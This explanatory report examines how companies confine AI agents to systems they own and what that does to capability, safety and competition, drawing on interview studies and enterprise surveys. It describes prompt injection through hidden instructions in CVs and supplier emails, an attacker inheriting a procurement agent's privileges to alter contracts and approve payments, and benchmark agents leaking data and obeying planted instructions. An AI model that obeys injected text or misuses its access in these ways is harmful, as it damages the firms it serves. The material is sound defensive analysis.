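# Confining AI agents to company-owned systems: effects on capability, safety and competition

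## What it means to confine an agent to owned systems

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can work through a job in steps instead of giving a single answer. Companies use agents for code, customer questions and paperwork. Many keep the agent inside systems that the company owns or governs, away from the open web and other firms' services. This confinement is meant to improve security, but it may make the agent less useful. Together, these effects suggest that agents are splitting into two tiers, with safe but limited agents in one and capable but exposed agents in the other. Testing that claim requires knowing which systems are inside the boundary, which is harder to determine than it seems.

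### The loop, the tools and the permissions

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop of three steps. The agent plans how to make progress on its task, acts using its tools, and observes the outcome, then repeats the loop. The model does the planning. A surrounding program called the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. A tool can be anything the harness can operate, such as a database search, a calculator or a web browser.

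Suppose a manufacturer puts an agent to work on its suppliers' invoices. A clerk asks which bills due this week look wrong. The agent plans a search, queries the company's ledger, finds that one supplier has billed for 120 pumps, looks up the purchase order, finds 100, and reports the difference. The manufacturer could set up this agent in four ways:

- (a) the agent reads the company ledger;
- (b) it also writes to the ledger, recording invoices and marking them as approved;
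- (c) it also reads the emails that suppliers send;
- (d) it also logs in to supplier portals, the websites where suppliers post bills and delivery records, and pays.

The same model could run all four agents, but the action-space grows from (a) to (d). IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) uses this term for the range of actions open to an agent, given its tools and its permissions on those tools. Agent (a) has read-only access, so it can look things up but not change anything. In computer security, the principle of least privilege is to grant only the permissions that a task needs. If the task is to flag mismatched bills, agent (a) has enough access.

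IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and information technology, distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, which is how far the agent decides its own steps and how often a person has to approve them. The manufacturer could run (d) with a clerk approving every payment, or (b) with no human oversight. In one of IMDA's case studies, an agent at Dayos, an automation company, has different levels of autonomy within a single job. It handles password resets without an engineer, diagnoses failed software connections but waits for an engineer to approve the repair, and does not handle security changes at all. Human approval is a safeguard, but it does not change which systems the agent can reach.

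An agent usually reaches a system through an API, an interface through which one program requests data or actions from another. The software that gives an agent access to a particular service is called a connector. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented as an open standard to replace the custom link that each new data source had required. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A common standard makes connections easy to add, so moving from (b) to (c) may technically require only one connector for the mailbox. A computer-use agent can work without connectors because it operates a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would, so it could log in to a supplier portal that has no API.

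An older definition of an agent takes its environment into account. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues from the time of GPT-4, treats being an agent as a matter of degree. One of its four measures is the complexity of the environment in which a system can reach its goals, including how many domains, parties and outside tools are involved. If the manufacturer's agent succeeds as (d), it is more of an agent by that measure than it was as (a). A definition can't establish whether it is also more useful to the manufacturer.

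### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them. This works because a language model receives its own instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides in a CV an instruction for the recruiter's system to approve the candidate, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

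For the invoice agent, the equivalent is an email with a hidden instruction to mark a bill as approved. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this weakness and recommends limiting what a deceived model can do. He passes on the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. No supplier may write to the manufacturer's ledger, so an agent reading a supplier's email should not be able to write to it either. Agent (c) breaks this rule. It can do only one thing that (b) cannot, which is read, but that gives an outsider a possible route to the ledger.

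### The settings of confinement

Confining an agent involves at least five choices, rather than a single yes-or-no decision, by the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its permissions.

| Setting | (a) | (b) | (c) | (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Ledger | Ledger | Ledger, supplier emails | Ledger, supplier emails, portals |
| Where it writes | Nowhere | Ledger | Ledger | Ledger, portals, payment system |
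| Live web | No | No | No | Yes, for the portals |
| Whom it serves | Finance staff | Finance staff | Finance staff | Finance staff |
| Other firms' agents | No | No | If a supplier's agent writes the emails | If a portal runs one |

Reading from external systems and writing to them carry different risks, so IMDA treats access to these systems as raising both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Harm is more likely because the agent reads untrusted text, and more severe because the agent can leak data to an outside service or overwhelm that service with requests. Web access can also be partial. For example, the manufacturer could allow three named portals and block every other site.

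A firm that calls its agents "internal" may be describing who uses them rather than which systems they can reach. All four agents in the table work only for the finance department, but one of them logs in to other companies' websites and moves money. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found two dominant patterns: productivity agents for staff and tightly limited agents for customers. Their examples of agents for staff include coding agents such as Claude Code and assistants that arrange bookings, which would normally involve somebody else's system. The same report also lists coding agents on long tasks among its examples of open environments, because they call outside APIs that nobody has vetted. Conversely, a shop's customer-service agent may take questions from any stranger but read only the shop's own catalogue.

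The five settings also don't measure how much harm an agent could do inside the boundary. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a case similar to that of the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. The agencies advise organisations never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company would struggle to follow that advice with agent (b), even if the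 agent never left the company's systems, but might follow it fairly easily with an agent that only reads public price lists on the web.

### What counts as owned

A system is best treated as owned, or first-party, if the deployer governs its data, permissions and logs, regardless of who owns the software. Companies more often rent their ledger, mailbox and personnel records as online services, each from a different vendor, than run them on their own servers. The manufacturer's ledger may run on the vendor's machines, but it counts as owned because the manufacturer decides who may log in, what each user may change and what the logs record. A supplier's portal does not count, even though the manufacturer has an account there, and neither does the bank's payment system. The test is not exact, because a software vendor keeps some control over which agents may reach the data it hosts.

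The mailbox is a borderline case for a different reason. The manufacturer administers it, but outsiders write much of its contents. The same is true to a lesser degree of the ledger, if clerks copy suppliers' descriptions of goods into it. An agent confined to systems the company governs can therefore still encounter prompt injections in text that outsiders wrote.

Some companies restrict agents more tightly than ownership would require. MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, told IMDA that by default it restricts the agents built into rented software to each vendor's own ecosystem. MSD reasons that vendors have tested their agents within those ecosystems, but that actions across platforms may not have been tested exhaustively. Under such a rule, an agent built into the manufacturer's ledger software could not open a mailbox supplied by a different vendor, even though the manufacturer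 governs both. So "confined to owned systems" can mean that an agent may work across everything a company administers, or only within a single product the company rents, where it can do a good deal less.

The agent itself is often rented as well. If a vendor hosts the model, ledger entries leave the manufacturer's systems whenever the agent reads them. Reid and colleagues regard the company and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent, but still consider the company in charge because it has authority over the system, even where the vendor operates some of the controls. IMDA is more cautious and lists reliance on an outside party's agent as a separate risk factor, since the deployer may see and control less of what the agent does. The two positions are compatible, because a company can have full authority over an agent while seeing little of what it does.

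### Three governance settings

Reid and colleagues classify deployments by relations between agents rather than by who owns the systems, using the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and trusts them because it knows where they came from. Under federated governance, several organisations place agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, written jointly or set by a mediator such as a marketplace. Each organisation governs its own agents and relies on those rules for the rest. In the open setting, there is no common authority, so an agent has to treat any other agent it meets as untrusted, except to the extent that voluntary standards offer a way to check.

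Agents (a) and (b) belong under singular governance. Agent (d) is in a federated setting when it uses a supplier's portal, provided the manufacturer has accepted the supplier's terms and the supplier's own agent works under the same terms. It is in the open setting when it deals with the agent of a new supplier that nobody vouches for.

Agent (c) is harder to place. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built on the assumption that a person is at the other end can look singular when it is not. Once the supplier hands its correspondence to an agent, a second, independently governed agent has joined the system, possibly without the manufacturer's knowledge. Reid and colleagues also state that an organisation enters the federated or open setting by choosing to operate there, which does not fit this case well. The manufacturer chose to let its agent read suppliers' emails, but had no say in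 who or what would write them.

The scheme does not fully capture confinement. It covers only interactions between agents, so it leaves out a lone agent that reads a hostile web page, even though that agent has left the company's own systems. It also allows "organisation" to mean a division or even a team, so two departments of the manufacturer with different interests could count as federated inside a single firm. Tight limits are also not unique to singular governance. For companies whose agents must deal with unknown agents, one option Reid and colleagues describe is to restrict their own agent to narrow goals and few tools, which makes it less general-purpose.

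### The two-tier claim in four parts

The claim that confinement divides agents into safe but limited and capable but exposed is really four claims:

1. Confined agents are less useful than agents with outside access.
2. Confined agents are safer.
3. The division follows the kind of firm, so that some sorts of company run confined agents and others run exposed ones.
4. The division lasts.

Claims about how confinement affects capability, safety and competition need different evidence, and some could be true while others are false. For example, confinement could make agents less useful without making them safer.

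Measuring usefulness requires comparing the same agent on the same work, with and without outside access. Agent (b) can record an invoice but cannot fetch a missing delivery note from a supplier's portal, so a clerk has to. How much extra work this creates depends on how many invoices lack a delivery note. Shavit and colleagues expected web browsing to make a model's answers more accurate, especially about recent events. IMDA points out that a coding assistant with up-to-date documentation may not need broad web search. Both claims are plausible, but neither comes from such a comparison.

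A safety assessment has to include harm that begins inside the boundary. No supplier can email agent (b), but (b) can still post the wrong amount to the ledger a few hundred times before anyone notices. Safety also depends on whether people keep to the boundary, because a clerk who pastes a supplier's email into the agent's instructions brings in outside text.

Some early evidence supports the link to the kind of firm. Reid and colleagues report that regulated businesses such as banks work under stricter conditions and that startups are more willing to take risks. But they add that most of the agent startups they know of sell tightly limited agents. Confinement might instead vary between agents within the same firm. For example, the manufacturer could keep its invoice agent on setting (b) while its buyers use another agent to search the web.

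The hardest part to test is whether the division lasts, because that requires evidence gathered over time. Reid and colleagues describe the patterns they found as those of an early market and decline to forecast where it will end up. It would help to know how many companies that began with something like (a) have since moved towards (d), and why. A manufacturer might let its agent pay suppliers because the controls on payments have improved or because its competitors already do, and these reasons would support different conclusions.

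## How companies restrict agents in production

Developers of production agents report giving up some usefulness for more control. They mostly restrict how much an agent can do without human involvement and what it can change, and less often whose systems it can reach.

The fullest first-hand evidence, from 2025, is in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed 20 teams between April and November of that year, of which 14 had an agent in full production and six were in a final pilot. Their online survey of people who build agents drew 306 valid responses, and they kept the 86 that described a system in production or pilot use. Most respondents who gave their role were engineers or other technical staff, so the answers describe how teams built their systems rather than what executives planned.

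### Seven restrictions and what they block

Six of the 20 teams gave their agents read-only access, the most common security measure mentioned in the interviews. One team's agent investigates failures in online services, writes a bug report and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to carry out. Read-only access prevents an agent from changing anything, whether by mistake or because an outsider tricked it, but it does not stop the agent from revealing what it has read. Under setting (a), the manufacturer's invoice agent could still tell a clerk about prices that only the buyers should know.

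A sandbox is an isolated environment, often a copy of the real system, where an agent can make changes without affecting anything live. Three teams used one. One team's agent migrates code to a new version in a mirror of the real system, and its changes go live only after automated checks. *AURA* (2026) describes agents that diagnose faults in recommendation systems. They have read-only access to production data and can edit only a cloned copy of the code, and a named person is responsible for every change that ships. How well a sandbox protects the live system depends on the checks made before changes leave it, and some work can't be checked quickly. The team behind an insurance agent told Pan and colleagues that it learns of errors only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

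A wrapper interface is software that sits between the agent and the company's tools and offers only selected functions. One team built one around its production tools. The manufacturer could do the same by giving its agent a function that flags an invoice, instead of a login to the ledger. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends a similar gateway for scientific instruments. The gateway lets an agent read a named list of variables and write only to the channels that a particular job requires. Because it sits in front of the instrument, its limits still apply if a check in one of the agent's tools is faulty.

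Another method is to copy the user's permissions, so that the agent can open whatever the user can open and nothing else. This should prevent a clerk from reading payroll records by asking an agent to fetch them. The one team that described this method found it hard to enforce, because agents can get around the settings when tools and documents have conflicting permissions. Copied permissions may also violate least privilege by giving an agent more access than its task requires. For example, an agent that flags mismatched bills for the finance director does not need to see everything the director can.

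In 16 of the 20 cases, the team also fixes the order of the agent's work in advance. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task, but it cannot skip a task, set itself a new goal, or take an unplanned step, even one that would help. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked inside a sandbox with rigorous automated checks.

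A step limit caps the number of actions an agent takes before a person intervenes. Of the 60 respondents who answered the survey's question about steps, 68% said their agent runs at most 10, and 47% said fewer than five. A limit reduces how far an early error can spread through later actions. But a harmful action can come early. On setting (d), the invoice agent could log in to a portal and pay a false bill well within ten steps.

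The last restriction is human approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of academic and commercial systems, found it in 15 production systems. In industry, only settings that define an agent's scope were as common. In software delivery, *From Assistance to Agency* (2026) found that most supposedly agentic tools still send their changes to a human reviewer. How much approval prevents depends on the reviewer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, found that people understand only part of what an agent is about to do and decide by rules of thumb, such as how risky or familiar the task seems. Some products also let a user approve a whole session at once.

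| Restriction | What it blocks | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Changes to data or systems | Permissions |
| Sandbox with checks | Untested changes to live systems | Permissions, and ownership if the sandbox has no outside network access |
| Wrapper interface | Functions the company leaves out | Permissions, and ownership if the company leaves out external services |
| User's permissions | Access that the user lacks | Permissions |
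| Fixed task sequence | Skipped or added tasks | Autonomy |
| Step limit | Long runs without a person | Autonomy |
| Human approval | Actions that a reviewer rejects | Autonomy |

None of the seven necessarily keeps an agent inside company-owned systems. A read-only agent, for example, can still read the open web. Confinement depends on which tools and data sources the company connects and which addresses its network allows. Some of the interviewed teams limited their customer-facing agents to specific document stores. Like IMDA, *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates autonomy from reach. It grades each on five levels, so a company can give an agent a lot of autonomy but little reach, or the reverse.

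*Minions*, by the payments company Stripe, describes coding agents that run on development machines with no access to production services, real user data or the open internet. Because a mistake can damage only one replaceable machine, Stripe lets the agents run with full permissions and no confirmation prompts. An engineer usually starts a job with a chat message and doesn't need to look at it again until the code is ready for review. The agents write all the code in more than 1,300 changes that Stripe merges each week, and an engineer reviews every change.

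Stripe also limits its agents in other ways. Ordinary software performs some of the steps in a fixed order, and the work goes back to an engineer after two rounds of full testing. A central server offers nearly 500 tools for internal systems and rented software, but each agent gets only a small selection by default. According to InfoQ (2026), Stripe's engineers found that the agents do best on well-defined tasks such as dependency upgrades and minor refactoring. For such tasks, confinement allowed Stripe to remove another restriction, which made the agents more useful. Similarly, OpenAI's coding agent Codex can act automatically inside its sandbox and needs approval only for actions that cross the boundary.

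### What builders give up

Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations "deliberately trade capability for controllability" to keep their agents reliable. One comparison in their data supports this. Agents run for more steps before a person intervenes when the data include prototypes and research systems as well as production systems, so teams seem to tighten the limit as they approach deployment. But this compares different systems, and those with easier tasks may reach production first. Teams also limit steps for reasons other than control, such as avoiding slow responses.

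The restricted agents are still useful to the companies that run them. In the survey, 80% of respondents gave higher productivity as a reason for deploying an agent. Of those who had evaluated an alternative, 83% preferred the agent to other software or to people doing the work. Interviewed teams reported that even agents that take minutes finish about ten times faster than a person would. The builders' accounts show that restricting the agents involved a trade-off, but none of these findings measure what an unrestricted version of the same agent would have achieved.

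Despite these restrictions, agents still serve customers and handle sensitive data. In the 67 survey responses that named an agent's main users, 52% of agents served employees, 40% served outside customers, and the rest served other software. Teams said in interviews that they often start with employees because errors do less harm there and a colleague can step in. Of the fewer than 30 respondents who answered the question about data, 69% said their agent retrieves confidential or sensitive information, twice the share whose agents retrieve lasting public data. One would expect this of agents that work mainly on company-owned systems, but it does not show how many companies had barred external services.

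The sample also limits what can be concluded from the figures. Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and events for agent builders, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Every survey question was optional, and only 111 of the 306 respondents said what stage their system had reached. The interviews covered only agents that reached users, so they left out any company that found a restricted agent not worth running. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 served outside business customers, whereas employees were the largest group of users in the survey. Pan and colleagues present their results as evidence of how practitioners approach deployment and caution against treating them as fixed measures of how common each practice is. They plan to audit deployed systems directly, which could show whether the restrictions work as the builders say.

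### Evidence from 2026

Models have improved quickly since those interviews, but smaller studies from 2026 describe similar restrictions. Reid and colleagues, who thank ten people for industry consultations, attribute the split between staff and customer agents to a trade-off between an agent's scope and its risk. Companies give staff agents more latitude because employees can review the output, or tests can check it if it is code. Customer agents do narrow, high-volume jobs. Some extract information from submitted documents, while others answer questions by following a handbook of procedures and refuse when they find no relevant source.

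A restricted agent is less flexible at solving problems, but companies accept this because a bad answer would damage their reputation and, in sectors such as finance, could break regulations. Reid and colleagues consider it unclear whether flexible, highly autonomous agents have any viable use with customers yet.

In *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) studied the gap between how companies try out AI and how they regularly use it. They interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about software development, and rated each company from 0 to 5 by its most advanced practice in production. Seven companies were at Level 1, where staff use AI assistants that the company provides. Four were at Level 2, where agents handle bounded tasks such as reviewing code or analysing logs. One was at Level 3, where several agents divide up a job under human direction.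 None was at Level 4, where agents build complete software from a general request, or Level 5, where agents also monitor and repair the software.

Four of the 12 companies had experimental agents that went beyond what they used in production. One, which works under safety regulations, had built a set of agents that breaks down possible malfunctions, rates their severity and produces a table of requirements. Safety-related use requires documented limits on how a tool behaves, and the company could not provide them for a system whose output varies from run to run. Another company put code-review agents into regular use and reported that resolving a bug now took hours instead of days or weeks, but its broader plans for automation stayed out of production. The sample is small, and it probably favours companies that already know AI well because the researchers recruited through professional networks.

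A single rating per company also hides variation between tasks, since the amount of freedom AI has depends on the task as well as the kind of firm. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), another interview study, includes an organisation that runs autonomous agents to modernise old software but leaves high-stakes architectural decisions to people. At several safety-critical organisations in the study, AI only completes code within components that people have defined.

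Usage data provide more direct evidence than interviews of how people supervise agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. Some form of human involvement was apparent in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are rough because Anthropic's own model classified the calls and the data exclude any review that customers do elsewhere.

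People also require fewer approvals as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they have switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

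Anthropic infers that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because the longest agent runs nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, to over 45 minutes, without jumping whenever a new model came out. If capability alone set the limit, each release should have produced a jump. The increase does not show whether users also connected their agents to more external services.

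### Unreliable agents or dangerous outside systems

Companies might impose all these restrictions simply because agents make mistakes. Confinement would then be a temporary response to weak models, largely unrelated to the danger of outside systems.

Much of the evidence fits this explanation. When Pan and colleagues asked respondents to rank their challenges, 38% put core technical performance first, a category that includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and user trust and 3% chose transparency and governance. Interviewed teams also said they currently put quality and correctness ahead of security. In *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey of more than 1,300 professionals by the software vendor LangChain, 32% called quality a top barrier.

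Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) argue for this explanation in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*. They gave AI models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop, and even the best model of December 2025 failed about 40% of them. In one task, a model had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns" and missed one from a customer who wanted a refund for a parcel that had already arrived. Such mistakes can happen without an attacker or an outside system. Ritchie and colleagues therefore interpret the ten-step limits found by Pan and colleagues as a sign of real limits in the models.

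Newer models outperform those, but they are still unreliable on some business tasks. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (November 2026) tested 15 models on a real company's database project. When agents had to deliver a working system, only 25% of runs met all three acceptance criteria.

The ranking of challenges is weaker evidence than it seems, because Pan and colleagues grouped defence against attacks with testing and connections to older software, so respondents could not rank security on its own. However, five of the teams they interviewed reported that existing security and compliance requirements on older systems had limited what their agent could do or where they could deploy it.

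Some restrictions guard against attackers as well as mistakes. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes agents that work automatically on software projects. GitHub assumes that an attacker could use a web page or a reported issue to trick an agent into leaking passwords and keys. The agent therefore holds no secrets and reaches the internet only through a firewall. It has read-only access to the project while it runs, and can only propose changes. After it finishes, ordinary software checks the proposals for forbidden operations, unwanted content and secrets before any take effect. A project can also limit the number of proposals, for example to three code changes per run.

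GitHub acknowledges a trade-off between security and utility, since coding requires broad access to tools and files. GitHub's controls would also contain an agent that was merely buggy, a risk it also mentions, but hiding keys and blocking unknown addresses mainly defend against theft.

Confidentiality provides a clearer test, because a company may refuse to let data leave its premises even if the agent never makes a mistake. Some companies in the study by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues had such rules and often had to run smaller models on their own machines. Participants described these models as less capable than the large ones that vendors host. A more reliable agent would not remove this loss of capability, because it comes from confining the agent to company-owned machines. One healthcare team told Pan and colleagues that it instead relies on a contract that forbids its model provider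 to train on patient records.

Unreliability therefore accounts well for fixed sequences, step limits and human approval, which builders say they use for that reason, but poorly for firewalls, hidden keys and local models. Unreliability and security can also be hard to separate as causes inside a company's own systems. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), 18 of 19 models sent sensitive data to the wrong audience, and all 19 followed at least one misleading instruction that testers had planted in business records such as chat messages and tickets.

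If this division is right, the limits on autonomy should loosen sooner than the limits on ownership as models improve, but even the limits on autonomy may take a while to loosen. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that help run IT services, recommends that companies start by giving agents read-only access to investigate problems while people keep the power to make changes. Agents would then take actions under supervision, and would act on their own within set limits only after repeated evidence from trials. The survey advises companies to expand an agent's authority based on how it has used the authority it already had, not on the capability of its model. Under that policy, the manufacturer would require a clerk to approve agent (b)'s postings until the agent had a record of correct postings in the company's own ledger, however well the model performed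 elsewhere.

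## What enterprise surveys measure and what they show

The interviews with builders cover too few companies to show how common confinement is. Surveys of executives and technology buyers reach hundreds or thousands of companies, but most measure something else. Their questions fall into four groups, which press reports often confuse:

- Adoption: does the company use agents?
- Data access: what company information can the agents read?
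- Right to act: can the agents change anything, and does a person have to approve it?
- Reach: can the agents connect to systems that other organisations govern?

To measure confinement, a survey must include questions about which systems an agent can reach. The manufacturer in the invoice example would count as an adopter under all four settings, (a) to (d), and its agent would have access to company data in each. A question about whether the agent is allowed to act would distinguish the read-only agent (a) from the other three, but not (b), which stays within the company's ledger, from (d), which also uses outside portals.

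### Surveys that ask about outside connections

A survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) came closest to asking directly about confinement. It covered 202 IT and security leaders at organisations that had at least 1,000 employees and were deploying or evaluating agents. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, 14% let agents connect to outside tools and data sources through MCP without restriction, while a majority limited those connections to an approved list.

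If 14% set no limits and more than half use an approved list, fewer than 36% can have banned outside connections altogether, and partial access would be the most common policy. But 36% is an upper limit on strict confinement only if respondents took "outside" to mean systems that other organisations govern. Some may have included rented software that their company administers itself, and a company whose approved list contains only such software is still confined. The question also doesn't cover agents that reach the web through a browser or an ordinary API.

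Only 49% of the companies with an approved list have a dedicated team that regularly maintains and audits it. The same leaders were also overconfident about permissions. While 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that another 38% granted broad access and reviewed it periodically, 8% granted broad access and rarely or never reviewed it, 11% gave an agent all the permissions of whoever deployed it, and 9% had no consistent process. Leaders' accounts of their policies are therefore weak evidence of what their agents can access.

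Stacklok's *State of Model Context Protocol in Software 2026* (2026) reports which systems companies want to connect to AI agents. Stacklok, which sells a platform for managing MCP connectors, surveyed 300 senior technical leaders in December 2025, 100 each from financial services, retail and software. Among the software companies, 63% were trying to connect agents to their code repositories, 62% to internal documentation, 54% to project-management tools and 37% to workplace chat, all of which normally count as owned systems. The survey did not offer the open web, a supplier's system or another company's agent as answers, and only 2% chose "other". This suggests that companies mainly want internal connections, although they might have answered differently if the list had included more external options.

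Jeremiah Lowin, who created the connector toolkit FastMCP, gave a similar account, telling the software developer newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer that companies use internal connectors far more than public ones.

Stacklok also asked where companies host their connectors. In the full sample, 13% kept them entirely on their own premises or in a private cloud, 12% had vendors host all of them, and the rest mixed the two. These figures don't measure how many companies confine their agents, because a connector on a company's own server can fetch public web pages, and one on a vendor's server can be limited to the company's ledger. A better indicator is the 47% that apply network isolation, which restricts traffic between a system and other networks, though even this may leave some external addresses open.

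Employees can also take data out of company systems, even when the company's own agents stay within them. For Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), the research firm Apprize360 surveyed 292 executives and 492 office workers in seven countries. Of the workers, 52% had used an AI tool without approval, 24% of them regularly. Among those who used unapproved tools, 54% had shared internal messages and emails with AI, and 39% had shared confidential company documents. Most said using their own account was easier. These figures include chatbots and writing assistants as well as agents. The share of workers using unapproved tools ranged from 31% in France to 67% in the United States. Across all the countries, 90% of executives were confident that they could see which AI tools their organisation used.

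### Look-up access and the right to act

The most striking evidence of restriction comes from PYMNTS Intelligence's *Wholesale Writes the AI Playbook* (2026). In May 2026, this research company surveyed 60 senior technology executives at US firms with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. All the firms dealt in goods, and each of three groups had 20 respondents. When asked how much authority they would grant an agent today, the executives chose look-up access only at:

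- all 20 firms in wholesale and distribution;
- 18 of the 20 retailers and online marketplaces (90%);
- 17 of the 20 firms in construction and manufacturing (85%).

One retailer would allow some actions with human approval. The other four firms, a second retailer and three in construction and manufacturing, would give an agent no access.

Each group included only 20 executives, so one answer changes a group's result by five percentage points. PYMNTS Intelligence calls its figures directional. Even if the 20 wholesalers were a random sample, a unanimous answer would be compatible with a true share as low as 83%. The difference between wholesale and construction is only three firms and could easily be due to chance. The combined result, 55 of 60 firms or 92%, is more reliable than any comparison between the groups.

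It is also unclear whether the question was about current practice or willingness. "Would grant" suggests willingness, and an executive at a firm with no agents could answer it. Yet elsewhere the same report states that wholesale firms grant only look-up access today. A follow-up article, PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions*, restates the answer as a claim that firms "limit" their agents, and PYMNTS's *AI Connects B2B Firms' 3 Biggest Challenges* describes it as the access that agents "currently receive". The safer interpretation is that these executives were stating how much authority they would grant, rather than reporting an audit of their agents' permissions. The answer also doesn't indicate whose systems an agent may look things up in.

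Earlier surveys by the same company might suggest that firms had briefly become more permissive. PYMNTS Intelligence's *From Zero to Beta* (2025) and *Agentic AI Breaks Out of the Sandbox* (2026) each surveyed 60 chief product officers at US firms of the same size, in August and November 2025 respectively. Nearly all refused to give agents meaningful authority in August, but by November nearly 40% would allow some autonomous access, according to the 2026 report. The May 2026 result does not establish that firms then changed their minds, because its respondents held different jobs and worked only at goods firms, whereas technology firms had led the change in November.

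On autonomy, the news site VentureBeat asked more narrowly whether an agent may put a code or system change into live use with no human review after the change passes automated tests. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reported that 75% of July's respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already allowed some such changes or were building systems to allow them within a year. In August, the share was 56%.

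The two samples are only loosely comparable. Both consisted of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and a separate group took part each month. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026) reports 140 respondents in August and 108 in July. The August group included a higher proportion of people with the final say over AI purchases, 53% against 44%. This difference does not explain the fall, because the share also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%.

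If the samples had been random, the margin of error on the 19-point fall would be at least 12 points either way, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. But a margin of error does not account for differences in who volunteers, and another result suggests that the groups did differ. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% within the same month. Plumb presents this as growing adoption, but it would be surprising for so many companies to take up a tool in a month. A different mix of respondents could have produced both changes.

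The percentages also have different bases. August's 56% excludes the 16% of respondents whose organisations have no autonomous agents. Among all 140 respondents, 47% either already allowed unreviewed changes (27%) or were working towards them (20%). VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* gives 66% for June, from 157 respondents, which appears to cover the whole sample. If so, the comparable August figure is 47%. Between June and August, the share already allowing unreviewed changes fell from 34% to 27%, a smaller drop than in the share working towards them, which fell from 33% to 20%.

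Other surveys suggest that answers depend heavily on the stakes described in the question. In July 2025, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders, and Lichtenberg (2025) reported that 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes autonomously. Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) found that 5% of organisations let agents carry out high-stakes decisions without human review, while 60% limited them to automating moderate-risk tasks. VentureBeat asked about specific low-risk agents and changes, and 32% of its August respondents at organisations with autonomous agents already allowed those without review.

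General questions about autonomy produce results in between. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT application leaders in May and June 2025 and found that 15% were considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight. According to Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, people verify 69% of agents' decisions, and 13% of organisations use only fully autonomous agents.

### Data access and adoption

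In spring 2026, the Harris Poll surveyed 1,640 IT decision-makers in the United States, Britain, France and Japan for Box, which sells software for storing and managing company documents. According to Virtualization Review's *Enterprise Content Emerges as Agentic AI Bottleneck, Report Says*, 96% considered it important for agents to have access to company content, but only 36% of those using or trying out agents had connected them to trusted internal content "across many use cases". The other 64% may include companies that have connected agents to such content for a few uses.

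The gap between the two figures shows that many agents can't yet reach much of the information their company already owns. It doesn't measure confinement, because both figures concern information inside the company. The most common barrier was concern about security and privacy, which 38% chose, followed by regulation at 29%. Others included data scattered across systems (25%), trouble integrating AI with existing systems (24%), and a lack of necessary permissions or access controls (21%). Salesforce similarly reports that companies run an average of 957 applications but connect only 27% of them to one another.

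Survey figures for "access" can also measure adoption. Grant Thornton surveyed 950 business leaders in February and March 2026 and reported that nearly three in four organisations give agents access to their data and processes, a total that includes every organisation piloting, scaling or fully running agents. Grant Thornton's *Technology industry* (2026) reports that 38% of organisations across all industries were scaling agents or had fully integrated them, so nearly half of those counted as giving access were still running pilots. The total would include both an organisation whose agent reads one test database and an organisation whose agent pays suppliers.

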